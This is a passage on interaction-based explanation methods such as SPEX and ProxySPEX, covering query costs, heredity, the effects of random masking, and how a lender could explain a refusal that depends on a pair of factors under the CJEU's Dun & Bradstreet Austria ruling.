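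The ProxySPEX experiments used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n queries, where n is the number of features. This is about 1,300 to 5,300 queries for 100 features, and about 4,100 to 16,400 for a 256-word review. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX reproduced outputs about 15% to 25% better than the lasso with single features. ProxySPEX also kept improving with more queries after the lasso had stopped.

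ProxySPEX works because boosted trees find an interaction most easily when its features also have effects of their own. Butler and colleagues tested whether interactions in real models follow this pattern, which is a form of heredity. They applied SPEX, which does not assume heredity, to 20 examples from a sentiment task and 20 from an image-captioning task. They took the feature sets with the largest coefficients, removed one feature at a time from each, and checked whether the remaining set also had one of the largest coefficients. On average, more than 80% of these smaller sets did.

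That figure is weaker evidence for heredity than it appears, because it includes single words. Removing the only word from a set leaves the empty set, which stands for the constant term and is usually on the list, so single words nearly always pass. A list with the constant, seven single words, and two pairs whose members have no main effects would score 80%, although neither pair satisfies even weak heredity. The success of the boosted trees is better evidence that heredity usually holds in these tasks.

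Masking also tends to create heredity. Suppose a model responds only when two words are both visible. Masking either one removes the response, so each word has a main effect in the masked data, even though neither does anything alone. With the ±1 coding, the response is (1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂)/4, so the main effects are as large as the interaction. An auditor who screens single words first would find both words. But a double negative may have weak main effects or none, and ProxySPEX could miss it for the same reason that a marginal ranking could.

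### What masking does to the text

Random masking produces text that no one would write. Masking the third and fourth words of "The sequel truly elevated the original", an example from Butler and colleagues, leaves a sentence without a verb. Each query hides about half of the words. For a 256-word review, 95% of the queries hide between 112 and 144 words, so almost none leave the review nearly complete. The model therefore has to extrapolate, much as it does when an auditor shuffles correlated features. DistilBERT, used for the sentiment task, was trained partly to fill in masked words, so it has at least been trained on text with gaps, while the Llama models used for question answering were trained mainly on complete text.

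The test queries were randomly masked too, so an auditor can't tell from the accuracy figures whether the interactions occur in ordinary text. The auditor can check an important pair by writing a small factorial experiment in natural language. For the double negative, four grammatical sentences are enough.

| | "fails to impress" | "manages to impress" |
|---|---|---|
| "Her acting never…" | Praise | Criticism |
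| "Her acting always…" | Criticism | Praise |

If the model's scores follow this table, the interaction does not depend on the masks. SPEX or ProxySPEX would then find candidate pairs, and the factorial experiment would test them on text the model might actually receive.

### Pairs as reasons for a decision

Organizations that must explain automated decisions have to express such pairs in words. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2025) held that people in this position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It must also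 allow people to understand which of their data the company used and how. The ruling is not about interactions, but the earlier example of two lenders sending the same refusal letter shows how a list of single reasons can fall short of this requirement. If a lender refuses applicants only when they have both a missed payment and heavy card use, it could explain, "We refused you because you had both a missed payment and heavy card use. Neither alone would have led to a refusal." This is concise and tells the applicant what would have changed the result, as the Court suggested. The same approach may apply to lenders under the EU's consumer credit directive, since *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that its wording on explanations resembles that of the data protection law in this case. Such advice can become outdated, however. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect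 Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a loan applicant who follows the advice but is two years older when she reapplies, so the same change may no longer be enough. A lender that gives a pair as a reason should therefore also state which other details it assumes will stay the same.
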